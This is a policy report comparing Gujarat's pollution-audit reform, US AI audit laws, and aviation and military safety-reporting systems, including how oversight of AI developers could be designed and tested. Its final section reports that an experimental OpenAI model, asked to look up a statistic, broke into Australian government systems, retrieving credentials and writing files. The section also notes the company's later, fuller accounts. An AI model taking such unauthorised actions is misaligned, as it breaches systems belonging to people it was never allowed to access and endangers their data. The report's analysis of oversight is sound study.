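The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. The board threatened closure or disconnected utilities in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have reduced their pollution where an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

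The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few ordinary plants had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent lowers the estimate to 0.11. The researchers thought the high readings were genuine because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. Even with the reform, roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year, about the same share as without it. Some weapon programmes similarly avoided cyber tests.

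### Why no single change can take the credit

The researchers introduced the changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, and because they thought some would fail alone. Without back-checks, auditors could keep the higher pay, or share it with the plant, and still invent readings. Back-checks would deter less if plants chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors at the old price would have left many unable to afford the measurements.

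The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants when the bonus took effect. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier just then, so the auditors had probably begun reporting more honestly. But every reformed plant moved to the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed at the turn of the year could explain the jump.

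A government that copied only the cheapest part of the package therefore could not expect the same 80 per cent reduction. A two-year trial also cannot show whether the benefit would last, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What differs when the auditor judges AI

An AI auditor may have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and honest experts can disagree about that. Measuring a chimney's emissions leaves less room for disagreement, because technicians are looking for one number and the law sets a limit for it.

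Even when an audit result is a number, it varies by chance. Suppose a model fails in 2 per cent of runs and two honest teams each run it 100 times. There is a 13 per cent chance that the first team sees no failures, and a 32 per cent chance that the second sees three or more. An overseer who punished the first team for the discrepancy would be punishing an honest team for chance variation. The back-checker would need enough runs and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have updated since the audit.

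Gujarat's accuracy bonus would also work badly for AI audits, because it rewarded auditors for agreeing with the back-checker. The most valuable finding in an AI audit may be a flaw that nobody else thought to look for. If the back-checker missed it, the auditor who found it would look inaccurate and lose money. A better scheme would pay auditors for findings that a second team can reproduce and deduct money for serious flaws they should have found.

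The number of qualified firms also matters. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and any of them could take the required samples. Far fewer teams can test whether an advanced model could help someone make biological weapons, and a lottery might assign that job to specialists in medical bias. One advantage of a small market is that a well-known auditor has more reputation to lose, but Duflo and colleagues add that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

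Some parts of an AI audit, such as comparing a developer's logs with its published results, are closer to measuring pollution. A second auditor could repeat those checks and expect the same answers.

### The new audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois passed the first American law requiring audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law, SB 315, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the earliest date for the annual audits to begin. California followed in September 2026 with SB 813, which creates a category of state-designated auditors, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors.

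The Illinois entries in the table follow the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature. The California entries follow the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer | The company, if it wants an audit | The company, from registered auditors only after 2028 |
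| Who pays | The developer | The company, at market rates | Whoever buys the audit |
| Who sees the report | The developer in full, the state and the public with redactions | No duty to publish reports on individual companies | The audited company |
| Who checks the auditor | Nobody has to repeat the work | A state agency, which can withdraw the designation | The same agency, which can investigate complaints and remove auditors |
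| Military uses | Harm from lawful federal activity does not count | No specific clause | No specific clause in the digest |

In both states, a developer can still choose its auditor. Illinois and SB 813 forbid a fee that depends on the result, so the developer can't pay extra for a clean report. But it can pay a strict auditor in full and hire someone else the next year, so being strict can still cost the auditor $4 million.

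The other safeguards resemble those Gujarat had before the experiment. Illinois requires auditors to show competence and avoid financial ties to the developer, and California can remove auditors for misconduct. In Gujarat, similar rules and a limit of three consecutive years with the same auditor did not prevent widespread false reporting when hardly anyone repeated the auditors' measurements. American AI auditors may behave better because they will work under more public scrutiny, but the rules give them little protection if they lose a client for being honest.

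#### What an Illinois auditor examines

The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's safety requirements, which include following a safety framework that the developer writes itself. Writing its own framework makes the audit easier to pass, just as setting its own pollution limit would for an industrial plant. The developer must publish the framework and explain any major change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least notice if it lowers its standards.

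The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or restrict note-taking to protect trade secrets or national security. Those limits would make a later back-check harder. The developer also redacts the report before it goes to the Illinois Attorney General, the state's emergency management agency and the public. It must describe and justify each redaction, and keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in service and for five years afterwards.

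Under the Illinois act, a first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million each. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the first penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's sales. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because an honest report could lead to closure. The Illinois penalties are much milder, so even honest audits may change little there unless customers and investors also react. The act lists no penalty for auditors who sign false reports.

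Legislators disagreed about the auditing rules. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, who saw nothing to stop "my next-door neighbor" from becoming an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could be an auditor. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". This objection has some merit where a framework promises "appropriate" safeguards, but a developer can avoid much of the problem by making specific promises.

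The Illinois audit would cover few military flaws. The act concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A model that misreads radar images for the Pentagon would probably fall outside the audit on both grounds.

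#### What California's designation adds

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits. California's SB 813 did not change that, since no company has to hire one of the state's "independent verification organisations". The office of Senator McNerney, whose bill it was, calls the framework voluntary.

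Companies may still want an audit because the act makes it relevant evidence if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system. The court can consider the audit but isn't bound by it. This gives companies a further reason to prefer a favourable one.

The Government Operations Agency, which must set the criteria by 2028, will have some influence over quality. It must develop procedures for suspending auditors who misrepresent facts, have conflicts of interest or keep poor records. Every year, auditors must report their methods and any changes in their funding to the agency and the legislature. These reports could reveal that an auditor depends on one client, but they would not show whether the auditor's findings about that client were true.

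An earlier version of the act would have had a state commission publish standards for auditors to apply, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final act, auditors propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply for designation. That allows methods to keep up with the technology, but the agency will need enough expertise to recognise a weak benchmark.

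AB 1405 forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. Without that delay, an auditor who hopes to join the company can apply the day after the audit ends. Dan Grazier raised the same worry about officers who test weapons.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

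The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that Donald Trump and six technology executives, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and courts cannot enforce it, so a company could presumably replace an auditor it disliked without breaking any law.

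An external auditor would be an improvement for a company that had none. Reproducing the Gujarat reform would require someone other than the company to choose the auditor, pay it from a common fund and send a second team to repeat some of its work. The auditor would also have to send its report directly to the government, since a company could otherwise delay or soften bad news. The audit would need to cover military uses explicitly, because an audit of the public version of a model may not reveal how the Pentagon's version behaves. The Pentagon could make these requirements enforceable by writing them into its contracts.

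Illinois's act lets developers follow a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the act's own. The accord is a voluntary promise, so it probably would not meet that condition.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific promise in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and question the engineers who built it, while an annual auditor might see only the finished model and the documents the developer chose to prepare.

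But working inside the company may also make evaluators less independent. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can make the same audit firms report more honestly, but those auditors spent only about a day at a plant each season. Embedded evaluators might spend months sharing offices and lunches with the people they assess.

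Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises themselves, and unless a contract or law prevents it, they can decide whom to admit and when to end the arrangement. An evaluator with a fixed term, a salary paid by someone other than the company, and the right to report directly to an overseer would have less to fear from writing a critical report. For military work, the evaluator would also need permission to see how the armed forces use the model.

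The federal government has its own framework for reviewing frontier models but had not published it by 9 September, when a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, outsiders cannot judge how independent the government's reviewers are.

### How many false reports a back-check would catch

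Suppose an auditor reviews 50 AI systems and an overseer picks ten of them (20 per cent) at random for a second test. If five of the 50 reports are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 69 per cent:

1 − (40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46) = 0.69

This assumes that the auditor cannot predict which systems the overseer will choose, that the models have not changed since the audit, and that a second test always exposes a false report. The last assumption is optimistic for AI. The final column of the table shows the results if a second test exposes a false report only half the time.

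| False reports among 50 | Chance of catching at least one, perfect retest | Chance of catching at least one, retest that works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 36% | 19% |
| 5 | 69% | 42% |
| 10 | 92% | 67% |

Back-checks are better at catching an auditor who lies often than one who lies once, for its most important client. A 20 per cent risk of discovery deters a single lie only if the auditor has enough to lose. If a lenient report protects $4 million in future fees, discovery has to cost the auditor more than $20 million. An auditor with ten such clients would lose $40 million if they all left after a scandal, so it should tell the truth. One with three clients would lose only $12 million and may take the risk.

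If the developer could not dismiss the auditor, the $4 million motive would largely disappear, and a much smaller penalty would be enough. This is why assignment and back-checks work well together.

An overseer can also look for suspicious patterns across many reports. In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was hard to explain innocently, even though no single reading proved that an auditor had lied. If AI auditors repeatedly reported failure rates of 0.9 per cent where contracts allowed 1 per cent, an overseer should send a second team to check.

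#### Planting flaws for the auditor to find

If a back-check disagrees with the original audit, the two teams may argue about who is right. An overseer can avoid this argument by secretly putting a known flaw into a test copy of the system. For example, engineers could train a copy of the medical summary model to omit penicillin allergies, then see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version of this idea by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the employee reports the change. They did not need to do this in Gujarat because pollution varied enough by itself.

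Planted flaws can also help estimate how many real ones the auditor missed. Suppose engineers plant ten, and the auditor reports seven of them along with 14 real flaws. If the real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones, there are about 20 real flaws and the auditor missed about six.

That condition is hard to meet because engineers tend to plant flaws they already understand, which an experienced auditor may find easily. A dishonest auditor who could recognise the planted flaws would report all of them and stay silent about the real ones. The method also requires the developer's help, and a developer that wants a good report could tell the auditor where to look. The overseer should therefore tell few people about the planted flaws. It should also make sure that the altered copy never goes into use.

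### The case for letting developers pay

A developer that hires its own auditor can start as soon as a model is ready, while a public agency may take months to arrange a contract. The developer also has a better idea of which specialists should examine the model. It may give more access to people it trusts, particularly if a leak could reveal trade secrets or a method for building weapons. It also seems fair for the company, rather than taxpayers, to pay for checking the risks it creates.

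Most of these advantages depend on the developer's money or cooperation, and a government can keep both without letting the developer choose the auditor. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and pay auditors from a common pool. An agency could keep a list of qualified teams for each type of risk, assign a team at random from the relevant list before the model is finished, and let the developer object only if there is a real conflict of interest.

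The strongest reason to depart from the Gujarat design is that learning how a complex model works takes time, and a new auditor every year would have to start again. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A three-year term that the developer could not cut short would let the auditor use what it had learned, although the back-checker should come from another firm.

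### Too few auditors with clearances

Random assignment needs several candidate auditors, and a classified system may not have enough. An auditor of a secret targeting model needs staff who understand AI and hold the right clearance, as well as a secure place to work. Suppose five firms qualify. If two helped build the system and a third advises the developer, only two are left, one to do the audit and the other to back-check it. If they expect to swap roles next year, each has a reason to be lenient with the other.

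The government can reduce the shortage by clearing auditors before it needs them and by paying for secure rooms that several firms can share. It can also divide the work, so that auditors without clearances test the general model underlying a military system while government testers examine the secret data, the connections to weapons and the way operators use the system. Each group would need to tell the other about flaws that involve both parts of the system, which secrecy rules often make difficult.

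For the most sensitive systems, public employees may be the only practical auditors. DOT&E already reviews weapon tests without depending on the programme office for business, and the Pentagon's own assessors were to handle the top level of its contractor certification scheme. A public auditor has no client to lose by reporting bad news, but its budget can still be cut, as happened at DOT&E.

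## Protecting the people who report: aviation and military accident investigation

Pilots, mechanics and soldiers work with a system all year and see flaws that no test revealed, while an auditor may spend only days with it. They often discover a flaw by making a mistake, so reporting it can mean admitting that they broke a rule. American civil aviation and the US armed forces have both tried to reduce what a reporter stands to lose, which is D in the reporting model, by limiting how anyone may use a report.

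### The crash behind the Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026). United warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

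The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the next year. But the FAA regulates civil aviation and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, so they had good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but does not punish anyone, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. Anyone may use it, including controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators.

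NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle a report. Two analysts read it within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. They may telephone the reporter to fill gaps. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps this strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA destroys the original, after which nobody can ask the reporter further questions.

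### What the limited immunity covers

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says the agency will not use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the violation elsewhere, for example from a controller, and record it against the pilot. It will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and did not reveal a lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The pilot must also use the strip NASA returned to prove that the report was sent within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

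| Event | Does NASA pass on the name? | Can the FAA use the report as evidence? | Does the FAA waive the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent violation, reported in time | No | No | Yes, with a clean five-year record |
| Inadvertent violation, reported late | No | No | No |
| Deliberate violation that is not a crime | No | No | No |
| Accident | Yes, to accident investigators and the FAA | Yes | No |
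| Crime | Yes, to the Justice Department and the FAA | Yes | No |

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and suspects that a controller noticed can spend half an hour filling out the form for protection if the FAA opens a case. The deadline matters because without it, pilots could wait and report only if the FAA opened one.

The insurance is worth little when nobody else saw the mistake. Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning implies that those cases should get the most generous treatment, but the FAA cannot reduce a penalty below zero and does not pay for reports. It relies on anonymity to keep D low enough that a modest wish to warn others is a sufficient reason to report.

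### From a report to a promised repair

*ASRS Reporting*, a NASA presentation for private pilots by Koteskey, follows one report about Los Angeles airport. A pilot had noticed that an area of concrete joined to Runway 25L looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so a crew might steer onto it by mistake. The report described a hazard rather than a near miss, but NASA handles both the same way.

In January 2023, NASA sent the airport manager a "For Your Information" notice, the less urgent of its two kinds of written alert. The airport replied that the concrete was part of a tunnel and had to stay. Workers had already painted it green with a yellow X, which met the standards, but the airport accepted that the markings might be hard to see in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the X and move it closer to the runway.

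The pilot did not have to prove that anyone had broken a rule, and the airport could admit a weakness without admitting a violation. But NASA has no power to order repairs, so they depended on the airport's goodwill.

### What the number of reports can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. In June 2026 it received 11,992, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026), and issued 35 alerts, or one for every 343 reports. It has received more than 2.3 million reports since 1976.

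The number of incident reports depends on how many people choose to report as well as on how dangerous flying is, so it can rise even as flying becomes safer. Suppose that dangerous incidents fall from 1,000 to 800 a year while the share reported rises from 20 to 40 per cent. The number of reports would rise from 200 to 320. An airline that punished managers for such a rise would give them a reason to discourage reporting.

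A drop in reports is just as hard to interpret. AIN's *ACSF ASAP Reports Dip, Altitude Deviation Still Tops* (2025) describes a decline in reports to a voluntary programme supported by the Air Charter Safety Foundation. The foundation suggested that seasonal effects and safer flying might explain the decline, but warned that employees might have stopped taking part. Reports to ASRS fell by 39 per cent in 2020, presumably because the pandemic had grounded so many aircraft.

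The count also depends on how reports arrive. NASA's 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, expects up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, of which 107,100 (85 per cent) would be forwarded by airlines whose staff had already reported internally. Easier forwarding may therefore explain some of the recent growth. Most reporters have also already trusted their employer's system, so the total is weak evidence of how many would report only to NASA.

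### Safety privilege in the armed forces

The armed forces use a different method because they have to investigate crashes whose witnesses are already identified. Their rule, called safety privilege, is in the Department of Defense instruction *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), last amended in 2019. Semper Admin's *DODI 6055.07*, a reference page for Marines, still listed the instruction in May 2026.

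After a serious crash, the service may run two investigations. A safety investigation looks for the cause in order to prevent another crash. A legal investigation gathers evidence for lawsuits, discipline and the public. Nobody is allowed to work on both, but the legal investigators can see the crash site and any physical evidence that does not reveal the safety team's analysis.

Safety investigators may promise a witness confidentiality only when they need to do so to get the witness's cooperation. They must make the promise explicitly and record it. Commanders may not use the resulting statement for discipline, and the Pentagon may not use it to decide who is liable for damages.

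If a mechanic tells a safety investigator that he skipped a step, that statement is privileged, and his commander cannot use it to punish him. The commander can still punish him for skipping the step if he also admits it to a legal investigator or the wreckage shows it. If safety investigators find that a crime contributed to the crash, they must suspend their work and notify criminal investigators. The authority that ordered the investigation then decides whether it continues.

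American courts developed the privilege after a 1956 bomber crash. The only survivor, Lieutenant Jack Machin, sued the maker of the propeller assemblies and asked for the Air Force's safety report. In 1963 a federal court protected the confidential statements and the investigators' deliberations, but not the factual findings of the mechanics who had helped the investigation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the privilege also applied to requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

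In *The DoD Safety Privilege*, Vadnais and King argue that without the privilege, witnesses would hold back and investigators would soften their recommendations. Safety investigators cannot compel testimony, so they depend on cooperation. The argument is plausible, and the Army officers who spoke frankly to Wong and Gerras only after twenty minutes of denials would probably have said less to someone who could discipline them. But Vadnais, a lawyer at the Air Force Safety Center, and King, a flight safety officer, have a stake in the privilege, and they do not compare testimony given with and without a promise of confidentiality.

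### The charge that privilege hides failures

Bereaved families receive the legal investigation's report and a briefing on it. In the Air Force, the president of that investigation must give an opinion on the cause if the evidence supports one. But families do not see the safety team's conclusions. If the safety team blamed a part that the service had known for years was faulty, and the legal investigators blamed the pilot, the pilot's family might never learn what the safety team found.

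Besides witnesses, the rule protects the investigators' findings, conclusions about causes and recommendations, including criticism of the service itself. A safety centre may release a report after removing details that identify the crash and the witnesses. The instruction forbids this when a crash is so well known that readers would recognise it anyway, so reports on the crashes the public most wants explained are among the hardest to release.

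A narrower rule could keep the statements secret but publish the conclusions. Investigators might still write more cautiously, and a conclusion can reveal who supplied the evidence for it. But the Pentagon already publishes some conclusions after removing identifying details, so it evidently does not think publication always destroys candour.

Congress's access was also narrow. Under a 1989 agreement, the chair and senior minority member of each armed services committee could ask for a briefing and read parts of a report there, but could not share it with their staff or other members. The defence bill that Congress passed in December 2025 included a provision, secured by Elizabeth Warren, requiring the Pentagon to hand over three years of internal safety investigations. According to Defense One (2025), the provision followed a 55 per cent rise in the most serious aircraft mishaps between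 fiscal years 2020 and 2024. That figure is better evidence of danger than a count of voluntary reports, because a service is very unlikely to miss a destroyed aircraft.

Secrecy also kept findings from people who could have used them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Help Maintainers Better Understand Mishaps* reports that, unlike aircrews, aircraft mechanics had never regularly received the training needed to see privileged findings. After a rise in maintenance-related mishaps, the Air Force offered the training to mechanics who signed a nondisclosure agreement. The moderator of an unofficial Facebook page for airmen suspected that the Air Force was "tired of accidents getting out". Offering the training under these agreements could both inform mechanics and discourage leaks, and one crew chief who spoke to the magazine thought the fuller accounts would help.

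### What official reviews found

The Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, shows how safety information can fail to reach other users even within one department. The Marine Corps, Navy and Air Force all fly it. GAO found that those responsible for the aircraft had not proactively shared hazard and accident reports with units in the other services. They had also held no joint conference or similar forum on emergency procedures between 2020 and 2025. A Marine crew could therefore have survived a problem that Air Force crews never heard about, much as TWA's pilots had not heard about United's near miss.

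GAO blamed most Osprey accidents on failed parts and human error. It also found that the military had not fully identified, analysed or responded to the aircraft's safety risks, according to the Associated Press' *Navy investigation finds Osprey safety issues were allowed to grow for years* (2025). The Navy's review, published the same day, reached similar conclusions. Both reviews suggest that protecting witnesses was not enough, because someone still had to share what they said and repair the aircraft. In February 2026, the Pentagon was working on GAO's recommendations, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2026).

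National Guard helicopter units had a similar problem. GAO (2023) recommended that the Army track safety recommendations through to completion, and that units use hazard reports when judging a flight's risk. The Army expected to set up the tracking by September 2024. GAO later asked for an update and recorded that it was still waiting for a reply.

Serious aviation mishaps fell in 2025 from a six-year high in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. The Pentagon has set up a task force to examine the mishaps. Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, told Congress that the force needs "a culture of safety and accountability". Safety and accountability can conflict if the people with the most useful evidence take accountability to mean blame.

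### How protection can fail

Immunity can protect careless pilots. A pilot who often forgets to check the altimeter endangers passengers even though each mistake is inadvertent. The FAA's five-year condition limits how often such a pilot can escape a penalty. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction* describes a case in which the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so he lost the waiver. This approach denies the waiver to reckless pilots but also makes it less reliable, because a pilot deciding whether to report cannot be sure a judge will find the mistake inadvertent. The report itself still cannot be used as evidence.

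Reports can also pile up without anyone fixing the problem. In an account that NASA published in August 2026 without verifying it, an air traffic controller described a near collision on the approach to Teterboro airport in New Jersey. A jet was descending towards another aircraft, and neither was on the controller's frequency. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. People who see nothing change may conclude that reporting is pointless, even if they can report safely.

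Formal protection does not prevent informal punishment. A commander who is not allowed to use a mechanic's statement for discipline can still give the mechanic duller work, and in a small unit colleagues may guess who talked. Safety privilege is weaker than ASRS here because at least the investigator knows who the witness is. But airlines have already seen most of the reports that reach ASRS, so the anonymity NASA provides cannot protect those reporters from their own managers.

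ASRS takes reports from individuals, and its waiver does not protect an airline whose rosters left the crew exhausted. The airline therefore has a reason to discourage staff from describing the rosters, although NASA removes company names from its public database. Military safety privilege, by contrast, protects the organisation as well as the witness, because nobody can use the privileged findings to prove the government liable. This protection lets a service investigate itself honestly with less risk, but it also makes it easier for the service to ignore what it finds.

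### Protection for AI staff who report dangers

No agency licenses AI engineers, so the main threat to an engineer who reports a dangerous model is their employer, not a regulator. The main American protections, existing and proposed, therefore forbid employers to retaliate, for example by dismissing or demoting the engineer.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Defence contractor law (10 U.S.C. 4701) |
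|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A bill in Congress | In force |
| Whom it covers | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former AI workers, including contractors | Employees of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors |
| What they may report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Breaches of federal law, serious dangers to the public or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Gross mismanagement or waste, breaches of law tied to a contract, and serious dangers to public health or safety |
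| Who may receive the report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues with power to investigate | Federal officials, Congress and managers | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, the Justice Department, courts and responsible managers |

SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports and to give the reporter monthly updates. That would have helped the tester who got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI, if he had been an employee in a job the act covers. But a salesman who learns that a model fails dangerously has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not of dangers that break no law. Like the Illinois act, SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity, so it may not help an engineer who reports a flaw in a Pentagon system.

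The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps. It names national security among the dangers and would stop companies from using employment agreements to waive its protections. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The contractor law already applies to an AI company's military work, but its thresholds are high. A model that omits an allergy from 2 per cent of medical summaries may not break any contract term, and a judge might not call the decision to sell it gross mismanagement. The engineer has to predict how a judge would rule before reporting, so uncertainty about the threshold adds to D.

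Classified information is the largest gap in all three. The contractor law gives no new right to disclose it, and doesn't cover contractor staff working for intelligence agencies who report on those agencies' activities. A state law cannot authorise anyone to give federal secrets to a state attorney general, and the federal bill protects only lawful disclosures. An engineer with a classified finding must report it to someone with the right clearance, usually an inspector general, and telling the wrong person can be a crime. The False Claims Act can give the reporter a share of any money recovered, but none of these three does.

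### A confidential incident system for AI

Railways have a NASA-run system modelled on ASRS, and people in healthcare and cybersecurity have built similar systems. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposed a reporting system for AI that would combine mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The voluntary part, which is the closest to ASRS, would collect near misses, such as a model that tried to delete a database but lacked permission. Companies would report serious incidents under separate rules.

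To be useful, a report would need details that could also expose its author.

| Detail | Why analysts would need it | How it could identify the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Another version may not have the flaw | Only one company may use that version |
| Prompts and documents | To reproduce the failure | The company can search its logs for whoever ran them |
| Number of attempts and failures | To estimate how common the failure is | Few employees run large trials |
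| Tools and safeguards in use | To judge what harm the model could have done | They may point to a single customer or project |

A pilot who complains about a runway could be any of the thousands who use it, but a report about an unreleased model might come from a team of six, so removing the name would not protect the person who wrote it. The analysts would have to share only the general pattern with other developers, for example that models drop allergies from long notes. People who report would also need a law against retaliation in case the company guessed who they were.

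Like NASA, the host of an AI incident system should have technical expertise but no power to punish. It would also need to be careful with its software, because sorting reports with a commercial model might send a complaint about a developer to that developer. When NASA asked for comments on ASRS in 2025, one person suggested using language models to summarise reports, while another warned against any automation that could not guarantee anonymity.

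A reporting scheme for AI could not copy the FAA's waiver, because there is no licence to suspend and the new state laws fine companies, not individual engineers. A legislature could instead reduce a company's fine if its staff promptly reported the flaw, which would give managers a reason to welcome such reports. As in aviation, the reduction should exclude deliberate violations and flaws the company already knew about. Otherwise, a developer could report a danger and keep selling the model unchanged.

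Military AI would need a separate reporting channel staffed by analysts with security clearances. They could promise confidentiality, as safety investigators do, and send each service a version of the finding that its operators are cleared to read. Someone would also need to record whether each service had received the warning and what it had repaired. GAO found that this tracking was missing for the Osprey and the National Guard's helicopters.

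## OpenAI's late report of a breach in an Australian government system

Protection from retaliation can help an engineer warn an employer, but the employer still has to decide whether to warn anyone else. OpenAI faced that decision in August 2026, when its security team found that one of its models had entered an Australian government system without permission. OpenAI told the agency responsible for the system about four weeks later, through an e-mail address meant for tips from the public.

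The breached system was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the agency Services Australia with figures on the country's public health insurance. On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages about the breach to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used these documents to reconstruct who knew what and when.

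### What the model reached

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had difficulty finding the figure and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, according to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026).

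At Services Australia, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, looked at source code and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened medical records. The statement also covers three other agencies. In New South Wales, the model obtained configuration data and logs from the crime statistics bureau. In Victoria, it retrieved aggregate health survey figures, which may have been public. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it tried but failed to get past access controls and apparently retrieved only public material.

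The Medicare case involved two flaws. The portal had a vulnerability, for which the government was responsible, and OpenAI's model had broken into a system when asked to look up a statistic. OpenAI's e-mail to Services Australia reported a "security vulnerability", which was accurate but put the agency's flaw first. The company explained further down that its own model had found the way in.

OpenAI's description of the breach also changed over time:

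| OpenAI's account | What the model read or retrieved | Files written | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail to the agency, 10 September | Parts of internal program files and settings, and a list of files | One small test file | No evidence of access |
| Public account, as reported on 24 September | Aggregate statistics and internal file names | Not mentioned | |
| Public statement, 28 September | Internal files, source code and aggregate statistics | Yes | Retrieved |

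The middle row comes from Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), which reported that the prime minister had alleged files were written, but that OpenAI had not corroborated this. OpenAI had told the agency about a test file two weeks earlier. If Novaknown described the company's public account fully, OpenAI at first told the public less than it had told the agency.

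The change about credentials matters more in practice, because an intruder can use stolen credentials to return. If OpenAI knew on 10 September that the model had retrieved some, its e-mail understated the breach. OpenAI may instead have found out later, in which case it was honest but did not say that its findings might change. An agency that relied on the e-mail could have delayed replacing its passwords.

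### Where the time went

The model entered the portal 97 days before the public heard about it.

| Step | Date in Australia | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| Agency staff find the e-mail | 11 September | 1.5 |
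| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber bodies learn of it | About 19 September | 4 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI accounts for the first 83 days of the delay. Novaknown counts 84 because it starts from 18 June, the date of the breach in US time.

#### The 54 days before OpenAI noticed

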